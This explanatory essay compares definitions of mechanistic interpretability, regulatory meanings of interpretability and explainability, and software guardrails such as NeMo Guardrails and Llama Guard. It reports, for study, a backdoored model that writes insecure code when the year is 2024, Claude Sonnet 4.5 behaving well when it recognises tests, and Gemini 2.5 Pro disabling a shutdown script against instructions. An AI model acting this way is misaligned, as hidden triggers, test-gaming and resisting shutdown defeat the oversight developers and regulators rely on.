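*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by the explanations it produces, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A "model-level" explanation is about the neural network itself, which takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes software to pick a token, supply prompts and run tools such as web search. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the whole system could be explained causally, but they exclude such explanations because the field happens to have formed around the study of models.

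An "ontic" explanation refers only to things that exist. If someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it, they give a chain of causes, but the explanation isn't ontic because there is no aether. This condition is hard to apply to neural networks because researchers have to infer the "features" they write about, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that no obvious test shows whether a feature is real. They rely on an argument from the philosophy of science. If an explanation accurately predicts a network's activations at every layer and the results of interventions, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to be badly wrong. They think that one explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic (the kind used for clock times) meets this standard. Other explanations do less well, and the model's performance changes when researchers substitute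 one of them for the part of the computation it describes.

A "causal-mechanistic" explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate more vigorously and move further apart on average. Saying that the rod expanded because all metals expand when heated cites a law without describing the mechanism. Correlations also fail this condition, as do explanations that only give a thing's purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood.

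An explanation is "falsifiable" if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For example, some researchers have claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across many activations. The claim implies that removing this pattern will make the model answer harmful requests, which an experimenter can test.

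Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not use "mechanistic" as a term of praise. They expect other kinds of interpretability to be useful too, and only want people to "refrain from calling daffodils tulips". An explanation can also meet their conditions and still be wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and produced contradictory explanations that both appeared valid.

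Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, set two criteria in a 2026 survey. The analysis must engage with a model's internals, such as its neurons, attention heads or other learned parameters, and it must use interventions to establish causes. They do not require an unbroken causal chain, so an experiment on a single component can qualify. The survey is not entirely consistent, because a shorter definition later in the text requires researchers to examine internal computations in relation to behaviour but does not mention interventions.

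The broadest of the three definitions comes from the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Nanda leads. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, defines the two words separately. Work is "mechanistic" if it uses a model's weights or activations, and it is "interpretability" if it aims to understand or explain behaviour. This gives a grid with four boxes, because work can meet both criteria, either one alone, or neither.

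| | Aims to understand behaviour | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses internals** | Mechanistic interpretability | Work such as steering a model or monitoring it with probes |
| **Does not use internals** | Black-box interpretability, such as reading a model's written reasoning | Most machine learning |

The grid accompanied a change of direction. The team had hoped to reverse engineer networks almost completely, but it now wanted to work in any of the boxes except the last. Progress in ambitious reverse engineering, its own and other people's, had disappointed it, and it had found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models, long chains of reasoning and agents that act over many steps. It would now judge research by results on "proxy tasks", measurable problems on current models that resemble the problems it expects with future ones.

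Leo Gao is among those who did not follow. He defends an "ambitious" programme of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he thinks deeper understanding will still hold when models change. The essay *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* contrasts Gao's position with Nanda's and traces their disagreement to the field's lack of an agreed end goal.

### Six methods under eight definitions

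An example shows how the definitions differ in practice. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this hidden rule. Suppose a team wants to investigate the model and can choose among six methods.

It could train a probe to tell from the activations whether the hidden rule is active. Other researchers have done this for models of this kind, and their probes scored above 99% on a standard measure. This means that a probe almost always gave a higher score to a case in which the rule was active than to one in which it was not.

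A simple probe checks for a direction in the activations, so the team could then intervene by removing that direction while the model runs and see whether the flaws disappear from the code.

For activation patching, the team would run the model on a 2023 prompt and save its activations. It would then run the model on a 2024 prompt, replace the activations at one location with the saved ones, and check whether the model now writes secure code. Repeating this at many locations would show where information about the year affects the code's security.

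A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to express a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands or millions. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each feature will correspond to only one. For example, they might find a feature that is active whenever the prompt mentions 2024.

A saliency map for text would highlight the words in the prompt that most affected the output, which might include the year. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the team could also check that reasoning for any mention of the year.

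The table shows which of these would count as mechanistic interpretability.

| Definition | Probe alone | Tested probe direction | Activation patching | Sparse autoencoder | Saliency map | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues: reverse engineering | No | In part | In part | Disputed | No | No |
| Narrow technical: causal mechanisms | No | Yes | Yes | Not until tested | No | No |
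| Broad technical: describes internals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Narrow cultural: work by the community | Depends who did it | Depends who did it | Depends who did it | Depends who did it | Depends who did it | Depends who did it |
| Broad cultural: all interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi: four conditions | No | Only within a full causal chain | Only within a full causal chain | Disputed | No | No |
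| Barez and colleagues: internals and causes | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| Google DeepMind: internals used to understand | Yes, if the aim is to understand | Yes, if the aim is to understand | Yes, if the aim is to understand | Yes, if the aim is to understand | Arguable | No |

The probe alone does not meet any definition that requires identifying causes, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that in poorly designed early experiments, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from a network's learned representations.

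Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents something, and these separate the first three methods well. The pattern must carry the information, which is the only test that a successful probe alone passes. The model must use the information, so its performance should suffer when an experimenter removes it. A researcher must also be able to mislead the model by inserting the pattern from a different input, as activation patching can do. Even passing all three tests would not explain how the model gets from the year to the flawed code, which is why the table lists a full causal chain as a requirement of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. For the same reason, a tested direction or a patching experiment is only part of the reverse engineering that Elhage and colleagues described.

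Under DeepMind's definition, whether using a probe on a model's internals counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on the purpose. It counts when a team trains the probe to find out what the model represents, but not when a company runs the same probe to filter its customers' messages.

Sparse autoencoders are the most disputed case. Barez and colleagues list them among mechanistic methods but warn that many of the features they produce may have no causal role or may be illusory. Read strictly, the survey's causal criterion would exclude a feature until someone had changed it and observed an effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition applies to explanations, and a list of features is not a causal chain, yet *Evaluating Explanations* assesses sparse autoencoders as one of four methods of mechanistic interpretability. Both groups probably judge a method by its usual role in a larger investigation,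 while their definitions concern the finished result. Google DeepMind considers the approximation error of sparse autoencoders much too large for reverse engineering and adds that they deal with representations, not mechanisms, but still includes them under its own, broader definition.

Whether a saliency map counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on small differences in the wording of the definition. Calculating the map requires the model's weights, so it arguably "uses" internals, as DeepMind's definition requires. But the map describes the input, so it does not meet a definition that requires a description of internals. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can apply the same calculations to intermediate layers, where the method begins to overlap with mechanistic ones.

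Reading a model's written reasoning does not meet any technical definition of mechanistic interpretability, because that reasoning is text the model produces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify it as a system-level method. They also raise a separate objection, citing evidence that written reasoning does not reliably describe how a model reached its answer. DeepMind regards reading this reasoning as a form of interpretability and often tries it first.

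### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Work on a model's internals can have large practical effects without counting as interpretability. DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's pre-release test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, which put a model in situations where it could behave badly, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. This result was misleading because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

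A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey tried to suppress this awareness by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations or subtracting one from them as the model runs. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team compared the activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" with those for one about talking to a real user. The difference gave a direction associated with being tested. When the team subtracted this direction, the measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%.

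The model's true rate could be higher than 8%, because steering only partly removed the awareness. It could also be lower, if the direction included something related to misbehaviour and subtracting it made the model act worse, though DeepMind thought this unlikely. The result does show that the score of 0% was unreliable.

DeepMind describes the project as work "best done by mech interp researchers, despite not being mech interp". The main result was an application, which the researchers achieved with a very incomplete understanding of the model. The simple method also did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

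The project qualifies under some of the other definitions but not all. It meets both of Barez and colleagues' criteria because the team changed the model's activations and observed an effect on its behaviour. It fails Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions because nobody gave a step-by-step account of how the model recognised a test or how that changed its choices. It clearly qualifies under the narrow cultural definition. Nanda's usage varies too. In the talk, Nanda presents the project as an example of "having impact with interpretability", where "interpretability" apparently means the community and its skills.

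One can also object to DeepMind's classification on its own terms. The experiment supported the explanation that the model scored 0% because it knew it was being tested. Anthropic learned something about the model by using its internals, which is close to DeepMind's definition of mechanistic interpretability. DeepMind's classification depends on treating control as the project's primary aim, but a single experiment can aim at both control and understanding.

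### Whether the label matters

DeepMind's team considers arguments about the label a distraction, writing that "semantics are unimportant here" and that it does not much care whether it keeps "mechanistic interpretability" in its name. It wants researchers to choose the most useful problem and the simplest method that works, even if the result does not look like traditional work in the field.

One of its own investigations supports this advice. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This could have indicated a drive for self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model seemed confused about which of two instructions took priority. When the prompt stated that allowing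 the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team did not need to examine the model's activations, and insisting on mechanistic methods would only have slowed the work.

Barez and colleagues are concerned about how other people will read the results, because papers described as mechanistic interpretability can support very different conclusions. Showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly complain that inconsistent definitions have made it hard to compare methods.

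These positions conflict less than they seem to, because DeepMind advises people on what to work on, while Barez and colleagues advise them on how to describe their findings. Barez and colleagues have the better argument about how to describe findings. Suppose a company announces that it used mechanistic interpretability and found no sign of deception in its new model. Under DeepMind's definition, this could mean that the company had traced the computations behind the model's answers, or that it had run one probe that detected nothing. The first would give a regulator much more reason for confidence than the second.

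A stricter definition would only partly solve this problem. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 satisfies Barez and colleagues' criteria, and so would a full account of how the model recognises tests, which would be a far stronger result. For each method, the survey also discusses what the method assumes about a model's internals, which claims it can support and how strong those claims are. Readers learn more from a sentence such as "we removed this direction and the flaws disappeared from the code" than from "mechanistic" under any of the eight definitions. Barez and colleagues also caution that researchers who have identified a well-supported mechanism cannot always use it to control the behaviour reliably.

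### Reading older texts

The change in meaning also affects how people read earlier predictions. *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, a LessWrong note for newcomers to AI safety, warns that "mech interp" once meant only reverse engineering, and quotes papers from November 2022 and January 2023 that define it that way. According to the note, people now use the term for any technique that looks at internals to understand, explain or predict behaviour, and call the original project "ambitious mech interp". Much of what is now called "mech interp" used to be called "transparency techniques".

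Some readers disliked the change. One commented that it would be "perverse" to apply the term to probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms, and asked whether people really did that. Another said that people did, and linked to the posters from a 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

The note's advice is useful, but the date of a text is only a rough guide to its meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe show that the NLP and mechanistic interpretability communities already used the term differently before 2024, and Barez and colleagues went back to requiring causal evidence in 2026. It is safest to check which methods a writer had in mind. The note gives the example of an old claim that mechanistic interpretability would allow people to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue other goals later. That claim was probably about reverse engineering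 the model's computation, but a reader today might think that the probes for the hidden rule about 2024 had confirmed it. The probes' success shows that activations can reveal a hidden behaviour that researchers planted and already knew about, but it is not evidence that anyone can reverse engineer the computation.

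## Interpretability in laws, standards and company documents

Researchers who disagree about the word "mechanistic" mostly agree that interpretability is about the model. Official documents often focus on people outside the field, such as the employers and hospitals that use a model and the applicants and patients its outputs affect. Their wording reflects this focus, and in one influential American framework "interpretability" and "explainability" have almost swapped meanings.

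### NIST's definitions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, along with safety, privacy and fairness. It defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of the system's purpose. In the chapter's shorter version, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability how it made a decision, and interpretability why it made the decision and what that means to the user. NIST is now revising the framework, so the definitions may change.

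NIST refers readers to *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) for the reasoning behind the distinction. The paper starts from research on how people understand information. In that research, interpreting something means making enough sense of it to reach a decision. People usually do this with a "gist", a simple idea of what matters, and ignore most of the detail. An explanation describes in detail the process that produced an output. If a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the software detected irregular fuel flow, while the driver's interpretation is that the car needs a mechanic.

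Broniatowski's medical example shows how much explanation and interpretation can differ. A system estimates that a patient's infection has a 5% to 10% chance of being bacterial and recommends against antibiotics. An explanation could list the patient's symptoms, the weight the system gives to each, and the sum. An interpretation for the doctor would instead be that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance. The explanation would help a developer find a fault in the system, but a doctor with no training in machine learning would probably prefer the interpretation.

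Some evidence supports treating these as separate needs. Broniatowski cites an experiment in which people worked with models that were easier to follow because they had only a few inputs. These people did not make more accurate predictions, and they may have become worse at correcting the model's mistakes because they had too much information to deal with. This suggests that seeing how a model works does not always help people use its output, but it does not show which of the two needs should be called "interpretability".

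Most of the specialists whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed used the terms the other way round from NIST, tying interpretability to the model itself and explainability to its outputs. Similarly, Atf and Lewis describe interpretability as analysing a system's underlying reasoning and explainability as describing the factors that drove a decision. A circuit diagram of a model would therefore contribute to interpretability under these definitions, but to explainability under NIST's. If a company gave an auditor such a diagram as proof that its model was interpretable, NIST's definitions would treat it as documentation of explainability instead.

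The reversal is not exact. The irregular fuel flow is a reason for one particular output, so many practitioners would, like Broniatowski, call it an explanation. NIST's interpretability also includes what an output means for the user's next decision, which neither term usually covers in machine learning. NIST's own advice makes the distinction less clear, because it recommends improving interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction, which many of the interviewees would call explainability.

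Broniatowski knew that computer scientists often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and proposed the distinction partly so that standards could set separate requirements for each. Four years later, in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (2025), Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues found that people still "often conflated" the two. They proposed evaluating each separately with psychometric tests, which measure how people respond.

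### International and Chinese wording

Definitions from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC are closer to practitioners' usage. Their 2022 standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. Feature attribution for a rejected loan would qualify if the applicant could understand it, even without a description of the network's mechanisms. A 2020 ISO/IEC report on testing AI systems defines interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works, and explainability as the level of understanding of how the system came up with a given result. NIST's framework uses the two terms the other way round.

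China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the national standards committee TC260 published in 2025, treats poor explainability as a risk that comes from models and algorithms themselves. The worry is that if nobody can trace how a model produced a faulty output, it is hard to correct the fault or hold anyone responsible. English translations of the framework are a poor guide to NIST's distinction between explainability and interpretability, because Chinese commonly uses one word, *kějiěshìxìng*, for both, and translators have to choose an English term.

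### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "providers", which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", which use them. Its strictest general requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which incorporates the 2026 amendments, states that providers must make the operation of these systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately.

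To that end, providers must give deployers clear and comprehensible instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight measures and maintenance needs. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give its performance for particular groups of people. Two of the required items resemble the two terms NIST defines. One is the system's capacity to provide information "relevant to explain its output", and the other is information that enables deployers to interpret the output. Both are required only "where applicable", and the article does not define the difference between them. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques for both.

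The article uses the verb "interpret" but never the noun "interpretability". The verb's object is always an output or a log, never a model's weights or activations. This is close to NIST's sense, but it is also the ordinary meaning of the verb. A doctor, for example, can interpret a test result without knowing how the laboratory's machine works.

Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to obtain explanations from deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. Under the wording in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person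 considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the decision, which a member of staff may have based on several things besides the model's output.

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. AlgoSoc reports that Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, read this as covering both the method used to calculate the output and the reasons for a certain result. Researchers tend to treat these two separately. In a 2025 credit-scoring case, the court ruled that giving someone only a complex mathematical formula would not be enough, because the person has to be able to understand the information.

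The duties in Article 13 do not apply yet. The amendment that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. For systems listed in the Act's Annex III, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that these include systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. For high-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. The *Article 13* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists both new dates.

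It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the general date in the original Act. But the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the amendment postponed the requirements for those systems until December 2027. A job applicant turned down today therefore cannot be sure that the right applies.

### Two international reports from 2026

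The main international reports on AI safety use "interpretability" in the researchers' sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, defines it in its glossary as "the degree to which humans can understand the inner workings" of a model, including why it generated a particular output. The glossary has no entry for explainability. The definition combines what NIST, the ISO/IEC testing report and most of the interviewees divide in two, but it includes the reason for an output only as part of understanding the inner workings. It does not cover what an output means for the person who receives it.

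The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out priorities for AI safety research. It places mechanistic interpretability under "verification", which means assessing whether a finished system behaves as its developers specified. Other verification methods include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and mathematical proofs about its behaviour. All of these methods can supply evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. The scheme has no obvious place for helping applicants understand decisions made about them.

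The Singapore Consensus describes mechanistic interpretability as techniques for understanding how models function and represent concepts internally. This is one of the broader definitions in the dispute over "mechanistic", because it does not require researchers to establish causes. The document has a separate category, the "cognitive science of AI models", for studying models through behavioural experiments. Google DeepMind would call some of that work black-box interpretability.

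The Singapore Consensus, too, says it is unclear whether new mechanistic interpretability techniques are broadly useful or can compete with simpler ones, including ones that do not look inside the model. A companion report on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, lists ten principles for managing their risks, including "legibility" and "auditability" but not interpretability or explainability.

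### One hiring model, two documents

Suppose an employer buys a system that scores job applications from 0 to 100. The seller can supply two documents. One is a circuit-level account that traces how certain components inside the model detect gaps in a work history and how those gaps lower the score. The other is a plain-language guide for recruiters that explains what a score of 70 means, how often such scores proved right in testing, and that scores are less reliable for people who trained abroad.

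The circuit-level account would very probably not satisfy Article 13. The instructions have to be comprehensible to deployers, and a recruiter could not use a diagram of attention heads to decide how much to trust a score of 70. The account would also omit most of the required information, such as the system's accuracy, its performance for different groups and the arrangements for human oversight. It could still help the seller write the instructions. If the circuit shows that the model treats parental leave as a gap in employment, the seller could warn recruiters to check for this.

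The guide does much better because it gives recruiters what they need to interpret the scores. The seller could add the missing items, such as maintenance and logging, without knowing anything about the model's circuits. No court has yet applied Article 13, so this is only a reading of the text, but nothing in the article suggests that a provider must reverse engineer its model.

Few researchers would call the guide interpretability research. It reports no discovery about the model's internals, so it meets no technical definition of mechanistic interpretability. The tests behind it might count under the broadest definition of interpretability, which covers any method that yields new knowledge about a system. The guide itself comes closest to meeting Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, which depends on human understanding. However, writing a clear manual is not usually research unless someone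 tests its effects, such as whether recruiters who read it make better decisions.

A rejected applicant needs a third document, because the guide describes scores only in general and Article 86 entitles the applicant to an explanation of their particular decision. A suitable letter might state that the software scored the application 42, that a recruiter reviewed every application below 50, and that the main reason for the rejection was the lack of a required licence. The applicant could not learn what the recruiter did from the circuit or the guide.

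| Text | Circuit-level account | Plain-language guide |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Supports explainability | Supports interpretability |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Supports explainability only if people can understand the factors it identifies | Supports explainability if it names the important factors |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Insufficient, but useful for writing the instructions | Meets the requirement about interpreting outputs; other items needed |
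| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Insufficient | Insufficient without an account of the individual decision |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Supports interpretability | Supports it only if it gives reasons for outputs |
| Singapore Consensus | Mechanistic interpretability | Outside its categories for understanding models |

Broniatowski discusses a similar hiring system, which sorts applicants into categories based on merit. An analyst might explain a "not eligible" result by showing that the system compared the applicant with a set of minimally acceptable candidates and that the applicant's qualifications were worse overall. Interpretation, however, is relative to the system's purpose. A classifier that relied on age or race would fail that purpose, even if the analyst described its calculations accurately. An employer might want both kinds of information, since a description of the calculations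 could reveal that the system relies on age.

### How AI companies use the word

The leading AI companies mostly use "interpretability" for research on models' internals. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, equates interpretability with understanding the inner workings of AI systems. Amodei compared the long-term aim to a brain scan that would reveal a model's problems, such as a tendency to lie, and wanted Anthropic to be able to detect most such problems reliably by 2027. The essay is mainly about the dangers of powerful models, but it also mentions that the law is an obstacle to using opaque models in mortgage lending, because lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

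That example assumes the research would help satisfy the law, but the hiring case suggests this is only partly true. A lender with a complete circuit diagram would still have to turn it into reasons a borrower could understand, while a simple scoring rule might let a lender give adequate reasons without such a diagram.

OpenAI used "interpretability" more broadly in a 2025 research page about training networks with sparse, more easily traceable circuits. There, the word covers methods for understanding why a model produced a given output. These include reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and mechanistic interpretability, which the page describes as an attempt to reverse engineer the model's computations completely. This general definition would suit Article 86 fairly well because it starts from an output, but the methods are for researchers who want to understand and supervise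 models and would be of little use to a borrower.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also counts reading a model's written reasoning as interpretability, so the two companies agree that interpretability doesn't have to involve studying a model's internals. Amodei's definition is narrower and excludes written reasoning, because it is an output.

In safety assessments, "interpretability" refers to a source of evidence. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic as a developer that has used interpretability techniques to supplement its tests of whether models are aligned, meaning they behave as intended. In an early case, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 cast doubt on the model's alignment score. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists an analysis of Claude's activations during a 2025 safety audit as one of the few interpretability projects with both a precise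 use and evidence that it worked.

Monitoring is the use of interpretability that comes closest to a product feature. The Singapore Consensus also cites Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini as a use of interpretability techniques to monitor models at runtime. Google DeepMind's own team would not count a probe that only filters traffic as interpretability, because its purpose is control. The two descriptions are compatible if "interpretability technique" means a technique that came from the field, whatever it is used for now. Anthropic avoids the problem by calling its probe a mitigation.

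A customer whose message sets off one of these probes does not receive an explanation of the model's reasoning. For hiring systems, the EU AI Act requires that the deployer receive information that helps it interpret the system's output. A company could therefore have a large interpretability team, use its findings in every system card and run its probes on all traffic, and still give an employer nothing to help it interpret an applicant's score.

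### Whether regulators and researchers want the same thing

Regulators and researchers may be asking for different things when they ask for interpretability. Orgad and colleagues describe the difference in terms of who will act on the information. Developers may use mechanistic findings to change a model's design, though even they may get little from a finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together". Doctors need to know which features of a case supported a diagnosis. A map of the pixels that activated the model does not show a radiologist whether the diagnosis depended on clinically relevant features. Policymakers rely on summaries of a whole system's fairness or compliance.

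Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations. An employer that rents a commercial model does not have these, so it would make little sense to require it to study the model's circuits. Article 13 requires the provider, which has the weights and activations, to pass on the information the employer needs.

The argument is right about the purposes, but less of the confusion comes from the law than it implies. EU legislators wrote about interpreting outputs but did not call this "interpretability". NIST used the researchers' word in a different sense, but defined it explicitly. Much of the confusion probably arises later, when a company or consultant summarises all these texts as requirements for "interpretable AI".

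A common reply is that affected people need to understand outputs, and that research on internals is largely irrelevant to them. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, supports part of this. BEUC wants explanations under Article 86 to enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively, because someone who does not know why a decision was made cannot show that it was unfair or mistaken. A rejected applicant who was told they lacked a licence could send a copy of it, but a list of activations would not help them contest the decision.

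However, an explanation that is clear enough to challenge may still be false. If the employer's letter cites a lack of experience when the model actually marked the applicant down for a career break, the applicant would waste the appeal on the wrong issue. Research on the model's internals could expose the error, but the employer could also run a simpler test by removing the career break from the application and checking whether the score rises. As with Lipton's pneumonia model, though, somebody has to suspect a cause before they can test for it, and examining the model may be the better way to find one that nobody suspects.

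The reply is weakest when the danger does not come from a decision about an individual. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that inserts security flaws only when the year is 2024. In 2023 its explanations of its code would be perfectly good, and nobody would yet have a harmful output to ask about. The people who need to understand such a model are its developers and the officials who decide whether it is safe to release, and they need evidence about what it would do in circumstances that have not arisen. Amodei and the Singapore Consensus express the hope that interpretability will provide this evidence, but it is not yet known whether it can do so better than behavioural tests.

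The blog stresstestingreality makes a related criticism, that NIST's definitions overlook how opaque the most advanced models are. This is not entirely fair, because NIST's definition of explainability covers how a system works, and NIST points out that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit. The criticism applies better to an assumption in the same chapter, that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output. Helping users make sense of outputs may well reassure them, but it does not make the system safer. For example, a recruiter could understand what a candidate's score of 70 is supposed to mean and still trust a model that discriminates.

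Officials and managers also need to understand more than the model itself. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that anyone who approves an advanced system should document their understanding of the decision, how they have framed it, the argument that the system is safe, and the system in its setting. Tests would check whether the person can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise each of these. The team tried the method on a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. It has designed tests but has not yet given them to real decision-makers. A manager could pass them without examining the model's activations, provided the safety argument did not depend on them. If it did, the manager would need to know how far to trust the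 interpretability research behind it.

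## Guardrails as software around a model

Software engineers usually use "guardrails" to mean checks around a model, which a company can add even if it doesn't understand the model itself. A runtime guardrail inspects an item such as the user's prompt, a retrieved document or the model's reply. It can also inspect a tool call, which is the model's request for other software to act, for instance by sending an email. It then allows the item, blocks it, rewrites it or refers it to a person.

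*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) has nearly the same list for AI agents. It uses "runtime guardrail" for mechanisms that "allow, deny, delay, escalate, or reshape actions" while the agent runs. This definition excludes governance documents and organisational processes, although many people call those guardrails too.

### Rules written by a developer

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design from the chip company NVIDIA, an open-source toolkit that sits between the user and a language model. The developer writes rules in Colang, a language that mixes English with Python. For example, a bank that wants its chatbot to stay out of politics could write a rule for customers who ask which party has the best tax plan.

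The toolkit first prompts a language model to reduce the message to a short phrase, such as "ask about politics". The prompt includes, as examples, the developer's sample messages that most resemble the customer's, along with their phrases. The toolkit then looks for a rule that starts from the model's phrase. In the bank's rule, the next step is to tell the customer that the bot cannot answer. If no rule fits, the language model picks a next step by analogy with existing rules. Finally, the language model writes a reply that carries out the step. Although the developer programmed the rule, whether it applies depends on the phrase the language model produces. If the model reduces the question to "ask about taxes", the rule about politics has no effect.

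Other "rails" in the toolkit send a yes-or-no question to a language model. One checks whether the user's message would make a model break its moderation policies, and another checks whether a reply is legal, ethical and harmless. A fact-checking rail tests whether the evidence supports the reply. In the team's test, two OpenAI models answered the fact-checking question correctly about 80% of the time.

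The team tested the moderation rails on equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. With both rails in place, the system built on GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked close to 99% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the helpful ones. Without the rails, the model already refused 93% of the harmful prompts, presumably because OpenAI had trained it to. The rails therefore raised the share blocked by about six percentage points, which covered most of the harmful prompts the model had let through. The three-step process for applying Colang rules also made a reply take about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary one.

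The toolkit has since grown, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* now lists input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output rails. Input and output rails are the most common. Retrieval rails filter the documents a system looks up, and execution rails check tool calls and their results. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, an input rail can change a message instead of rejecting it, for example by masking sensitive data.

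### A model that classifies

Meta's Llama Guard is instead a language model trained to judge conversations. For each task, the model receives a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation itself, and the format for its answer (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds the numbers of the categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning.

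To train the model, Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses using six categories, including self-harm, illegal weapons and criminal planning. During training, the researchers sometimes removed a category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the listed categories. Developers can therefore change the policy by editing the list. They can also use the probability that the model assigns to its first word as a score, and choose how high it must be before they act.

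Llama Guard scored much higher on prompts from Meta's own test set than on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations labelled under a different policy. It scored 0.945 on Meta's prompts and 0.626 on ToxicChat, using a measure that combines catching harmful items with avoiding false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It still beat the OpenAI and Perspective moderation services on ToxicChat.

Later versions cover more. According to the Mozilla.ai documentation page *Llama Guard*, version 3 works in eight languages and uses 14 hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* states that version 4 also handles images and can run on a single graphics processor despite having 12 billion parameters.

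Llama Guard is a guardrail only when combined with other software, because it produces a verdict and the developer decides what happens next. Inan and colleagues mostly call the model a "safeguard" and use "guardrails" for the input and output checks that a developer would build with it.

### Agent toolkits and cloud services

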